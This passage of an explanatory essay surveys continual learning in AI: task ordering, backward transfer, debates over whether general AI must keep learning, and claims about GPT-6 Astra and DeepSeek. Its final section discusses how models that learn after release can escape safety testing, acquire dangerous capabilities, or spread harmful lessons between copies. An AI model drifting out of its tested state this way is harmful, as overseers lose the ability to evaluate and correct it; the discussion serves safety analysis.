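Nguyen and colleagues also favour putting hard tasks first. They train a small model on each task and estimate how well its features would transfer to every other task. The chain starts with the task that transfers worst to the rest, then continues with the worst of those remaining, so the tasks whose features transfer best come last. Training the small models on even one example per class was enough to beat a random order on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks.

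Both methods need the tasks in advance, although a system that receives them one at a time could collect a day's tasks and sort each batch. Keeping old data may also make order less important. When Dohare and colleagues trained a model on all classes added so far, its final accuracy on a class did not depend on when that class had been added.

### Later tasks that improve earlier ones

Positive backward transfer is much rarer than forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues found no substantial cases in Continual World, even though the robot practised every task twice. The clearest gains so far in language models and digit recognition were about five points. CRAFT achieved this on two old language tasks, and GEM achieved it on average with rotated digits.

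Tang and colleagues found larger gains on individual tasks. With their chosen groups and order, later training raised Llama's score by 13.5 points on science questions and by 10.7 on classifying statements about US monetary policy. But its score for summarising meetings fell by 17.1 points, so the average gain was only 1.3 points. Another model, Vicuna-7B, lost 4 points on average.

Gains are more consistent when every task is a new version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues used CLEAR100, where a network learns to recognise the same 100 kinds of object in photographs from successive years between 2005 and 2014. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on earlier years by an average of 5.1 points, and the best method, which also trained on all the old data, raised it by 9.2. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks with different classes, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 54.6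 points.

Even on CLEAR100, the gains nearly disappeared when the network started from ImageNet pretraining. Plain fine-tuning left accuracy on earlier years unchanged, and the best method added only 1.6 points. The pretrained network probably did well on each year from the start, so training on later photographs had less to improve.

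## Whether this is a step toward general AI

Iman and colleagues thought that a chain whose final model stays valid on every earlier task would bring general AI closer. Whether it would depends on three claims that people often run together:

- General AI has to go on learning after its developers release it.
- This learning has to change the model's weights.
- A chain of transfer steps is the way to do it.

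Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. For example, an AI might have to keep learning but do so by taking notes instead of changing its weights. Or it might have to change its weights, but continuously instead of in separate steps.

### Whether general AI has to keep learning

The answer depends partly on what "general AI" means. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total:

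| | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing long-term memories was the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. The tests for it include recalling the name of someone the AI met yesterday, summarising the ending of a story from the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues note that without this ability, users have to explain everything again in each conversation. They would consider an AI that scored 90% overall badly impaired if the missing 10% were this ability.

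*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same models with geometric means, which multiply the scores together and take a root, so strengths can't make up for a near-total failure. For example, GPT-5's four scores for working memory were 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9. (The paper replaces the 0 with a tiny number, because otherwise the result would be exactly zero.) An AI that stores no long-term memories scores badly on such a measure, whatever else it can do.

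This definition requires general AI to keep learning, but other definitions don't. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that general AI had already arrived. They pointed to the breadth of the language models of the time, which could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

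Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, asks how much useful work a model can do, which avoids the argument over words. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. The tools did these jobs at about a 5 out of 10 level but never got better at them. Patel's human editors became very good by noticing many small things about the audience and Patel's taste. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they learn from their mistakes and build up this kind of context, and less because of raw intelligence.

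Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, disagreed with Patel on his podcast. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar jobs would probably be automated within five years, because data on the tasks is valuable and easy enough to collect. Patel thinks that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

The two sides differ on how much of a job is the same everywhere. Suppose 90% of what a video editor needs to know applies to any channel, and the rest concerns one channel's viewers and its owner's preferences. A laboratory can collect data on the shared part and train a model on it before release. But the model can get the rest only after it starts work, and if the owner can't rely on an editor who lacks that knowledge, more data from other channels won't help.

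Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a person does. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected laboratories to release something called continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the original essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical about how fast AI would progress.

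### The DeepSeek transcript

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, appears to put continual learning at the centre of the company's plans, according to a transcript of an online meeting with investors. The transcript began to circulate in July 2026, and *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) dates the meeting to 20 May.

There is good evidence that the meeting took place. The South China Morning Post reported on it in June, before the leak, citing a source who said Liang had repeatedly stressed the goal of general AI. The wording of his comments is less certain. Fan and Li (2026) write in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions about it. Their sources said DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because online reports of Liang's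 comments had frustrated him, which suggests that at least some of the leak was real.

Other support is weaker. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the state-owned outlet Yicai also covered the remarks but relied on a transcript too. Beliūnas notes that a pricing rule in the transcript is consistent with a profit margin DeepSeek published in 2025, though a forger could have used that figure. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* is a translation of selected answers, despite its title. It includes a warning that Liang has not confirmed the recording and that the translation may contain errors.

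In this version, Liang tells investors that today's AI has taste and intuition but cannot learn continually, and that this is what limits agents. Liang wants to solve the problem before general intelligence because a solution would greatly speed up DeepSeek's research. Improving a model now takes so much labour that half of the company's core researchers are labelling data. Liang expects general intelligence to follow easily once a model can learn continually.

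In one exchange, an investor says that continual learning is what people abroad call recursive improvement, and Liang answers partly by describing how each DeepSeek model should help to build the next. That plan differs from continual learning because it doesn't require any model to learn after release. Each model only has to be good enough to help its makers. Liang also sees no ceiling yet on what larger language models can do. The transcript is therefore stronger evidence that continual learning would speed up DeepSeek's progress to general AI than that it is the only way to get there.

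### Claims that general AI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached general AI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". If they are right, general AI does not need the kind of continual learning Patel has in mind, since Astra does not update its weights as people use it.

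AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for general AI. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. For the imitation game, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions.

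The available results varied widely. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

If each task in a benchmark starts afresh, even a perfect learner gains nothing from earlier tasks, so Patel's argument about learning on the job can't explain why the scores are lower for practical work than for mathematics. To test Patel's claim, researchers would have to follow one system through months of work for one employer and compare it with a new employee.

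Some of the older proposals in the AGI Society's list come closer to this. In the Robot Student Test, a machine has to enrol at a university and earn a degree alongside human students. Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. A system could pass parts of both with what it knew on the first day, but in both, new material keeps arriving that depends on what came before.

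### Whether the weights have to change

The best evidence on Astra's learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The player gets no written instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, counts actions as well as completed levels, because the number of actions shows how much experience the player needed. According to AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

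GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning available between requests. The weights were the same, so most or all of the 37-point difference came from information kept outside them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a setup in which Astra could run its own code, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra wrote new Python libraries during play.

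This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that a model can't learn anything new once its weights are fixed. It doesn't show whether such a model can keep learning for months. Forrester, a consultancy, credits Astra with learning for only one session. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems but leaves out many other parts of human intelligence.

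Fixed weights have not prevented major achievements in mathematics either. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for the model, OpenAI credits Astra with helping to solve long-open problems. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. AGI Society cautions against crediting one system with the work of several.

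Hendrycks and colleagues consider long inputs and searchable records to be workarounds. They argue that a long input takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't hold enough for tasks that take days or weeks. They also argue that retrieving facts from a database can't replace a memory that builds up from experience. Yet most of their example questions could be answered from a saved note, such as a name or a shopping list. An agent with good notes might therefore pass many of the tests without changing its weights.

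Patel objects that written instructions alone can't teach a skill. If a saxophone teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, no student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. A model can pick up Patel's preferences within a session by seeing how a paragraph was rewritten, but it loses them when the session ends. Automatic summaries do not solve this. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement after condensing its history, because the summary left out the reason for it. In the experiments with agents' notes, models did similar damage when they repeatedly rewrote their own lessons.

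Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed are the strongest supporters of changing the weights. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough but estimates that using language skilfully is only 20 to 25% of intelligence. A language model forms its concepts by adjusting its weights during training, and Sutton sees no reason why this should happen only once.

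Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the model's input but thinks the weights must also be able to change. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are, for example, can't walk at first. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, even though this means replacing something that had been true their whole lives. A robot with fixed weights might cope with a similar loss if its training had included broken sensors, but it would have more trouble with a failure nobody had foreseen.

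Developers could also leave each released model unchanged and replace it often. Each new model's weights would contain whatever knowledge they had collected since the last release. This suits knowledge that everyone needs, such as recent events or a new programming language, but not one user's preferences. Sutton and Javed also object that people still have to choose the training data, so progress depends on how much expert labour a company can afford. If Liang really said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, that supports their objection.

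The line between weights and memory is also less sharp than the debate suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that long-term memory could be a LoRA adapter that training continually adjusts. A company could keep one such adapter per user beside a large model that never changes, and the system as a whole would still have weights that change every day.

### Whether a chain of transfer steps is the way

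At least one company already trains its models in something like a chain. Cursor makes a code editor with a model that suggests what a programmer will type next. Javed says the company collects data from many users and then updates the model once on the whole batch. Each update is a transfer step. Javed counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, because a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others.

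Training on one person's stream of experience is harder. Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it already knew, and that developers currently get around this by using large batches. Sutton's proposed solution gives each weight its own step size, which sets how far one example can move it, and the system learns these step sizes as it goes. Most would be tiny, to preserve old knowledge. The system would also keep adding new units with random weights, as continual backpropagation does, and training would determine which are useful.

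The two-weight network from the first section, with a = b = 0.5 after its first task, shows why both parts are necessary. The second task is to answer 0 for (1, 0). If only the step sizes change, training either lowers a, which makes the network's answer to (1, 1) wrong, or leaves a at 0.5, and the network never learns the second task.

Now suppose that one of the new units computes x − y whenever that is positive and 0 otherwise. With a weight c on this unit, the output becomes

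ax + by + c · max(0, x − y)

The new unit outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). If a and b have tiny step sizes and c has a large one, training on the second task lowers c to about −0.5 and hardly changes a and b. The network then outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for (1, 0) and still outputs 1 for (1, 1).

This example started with the right unit and step sizes, but a real network has to discover both, among billions of weights, while it is learning. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two parts within the next couple of years, but they have not yet reported results from a large model. The published experiments with continual backpropagation showed that networks kept their ability to learn, but not that they remembered what they had learned.

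The plan also has a different starting point from most of the chains in earlier sections. Javed says one can't take an existing language model and start updating it with these algorithms, because the model has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks the large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. According to Patel's notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton thinks developers will need a new architecture however far they scale up language models. An agent built on it would learn all the time, with no special training phase.

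Sutton expects developers to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new robot from scratch. This would still resemble a chain of transfer steps, because each copy starts from what an earlier robot learned, but no boundary would separate one task from the next.

Liang doesn't name a method. According to the transcript, DeepSeek has many promising ideas, but nobody has found one that really works, and the answer may be several technologies instead of one. A Chinese researcher in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* similarly says that people don't know how to do continual learning, or even whether it is possible.

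Most chains also don't match what people want from an AI that learns on the job. A transfer step usually trains on hundreds or thousands of examples of a clearly defined task. But an employee may hear a correction only once, and Hendrycks and colleagues test memory of things that happened once. Musser reports that Joscha Bach, an early researcher on general AI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. A model could stay valid on every task in a long chain and still need far too many examples for each one.

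A perfect chain would leave other gaps. If GPT-5 had earned full marks for storing long-term memories, with its other scores unchanged, its total under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general AI would have risen from 57% to 67%. Better learning would presumably help with some of the remaining 33 points, but GPT-5 also lost points for weaknesses in vision and speed and for its tendency to make up facts.

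Liang and the founders of Oak Lab disagree about how much work would remain after continual learning is solved. Liang expects the rest to be easy. Sutton and Javed say that an agent also has to form its own abstractions, learn from experience how the world behaves in terms of them, and use this knowledge to plan. Continual learning in deep networks is the second of twelve steps in Sutton's 2022 research plan, though he considers it almost the most important because it makes the others possible. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes Liang's confidence as part of a highly personal worldview, and in the translated answers Liang gives little argument for it beyond the expected gain in research speed.

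### Safety testing of a model that keeps learning

If models keep changing after release, developers can no longer rely on having tested the version people use. In the interview, Sutton says the knowledge in a language model stays correct today because people did a lot of post-training, made sure it was right and then froze the model. Oak Lab wants a system that keeps its own knowledge consistent as it learns. That would help with accuracy, but it would not make the system safe, because an agent can have consistent knowledge and use it for something its users don't want.

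If a full safety evaluation takes two weeks and the model updates every night, the results describe a version that is 14 updates old by the time the testers finish. Personal versions are even harder to evaluate. Suppose a million users each have an adapter that learns from them, and one adapter in 10,000 has picked up dangerous behaviour. There would be 100 dangerous adapters, but testers who checked 1,000 adapters at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them.

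Learning after release can also make a model more capable than it was in testing. A developer might release a model because it was too weak at some dangerous task to do serious harm, but that reason would no longer hold if the model later learned the task. Patel's 2025 essay describes an extreme case in which copies of one AI work in jobs across the economy and pool what they learn, so in effect a single system learns every job. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. If copies shared their lessons, harmful ones could spread as easily as useful ones. By December 2025 Patel was arguing that progress would be gradual and that the first laboratory to make progress would not get far ahead of the others. If so, developers would have some time to adapt their tests.

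Official reviews are also timed around a model's release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) describes a voluntary US government review of Astra before its launch. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. If a model keeps learning, a review before launch covers only the version that launches. The Commission's powers could in principle apply to later versions, but someone would have to decide how much a model may change before it needs another evaluation.

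A chain of separate steps has an advantage over a continuous stream because each step ends with a fixed model, which developers can test before anyone uses it and withdraw if something goes wrong. Cursor's batch updates allow such a test. An agent that learns from every interaction allows it only if its developers hold back each change until they have tested it.

If new learning goes into notes instead of weights, developers have to test the model together with its notes. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of general AI never came up in the four-hour DeepSeek meeting, where continual learning was treated as the most important problem to solve.
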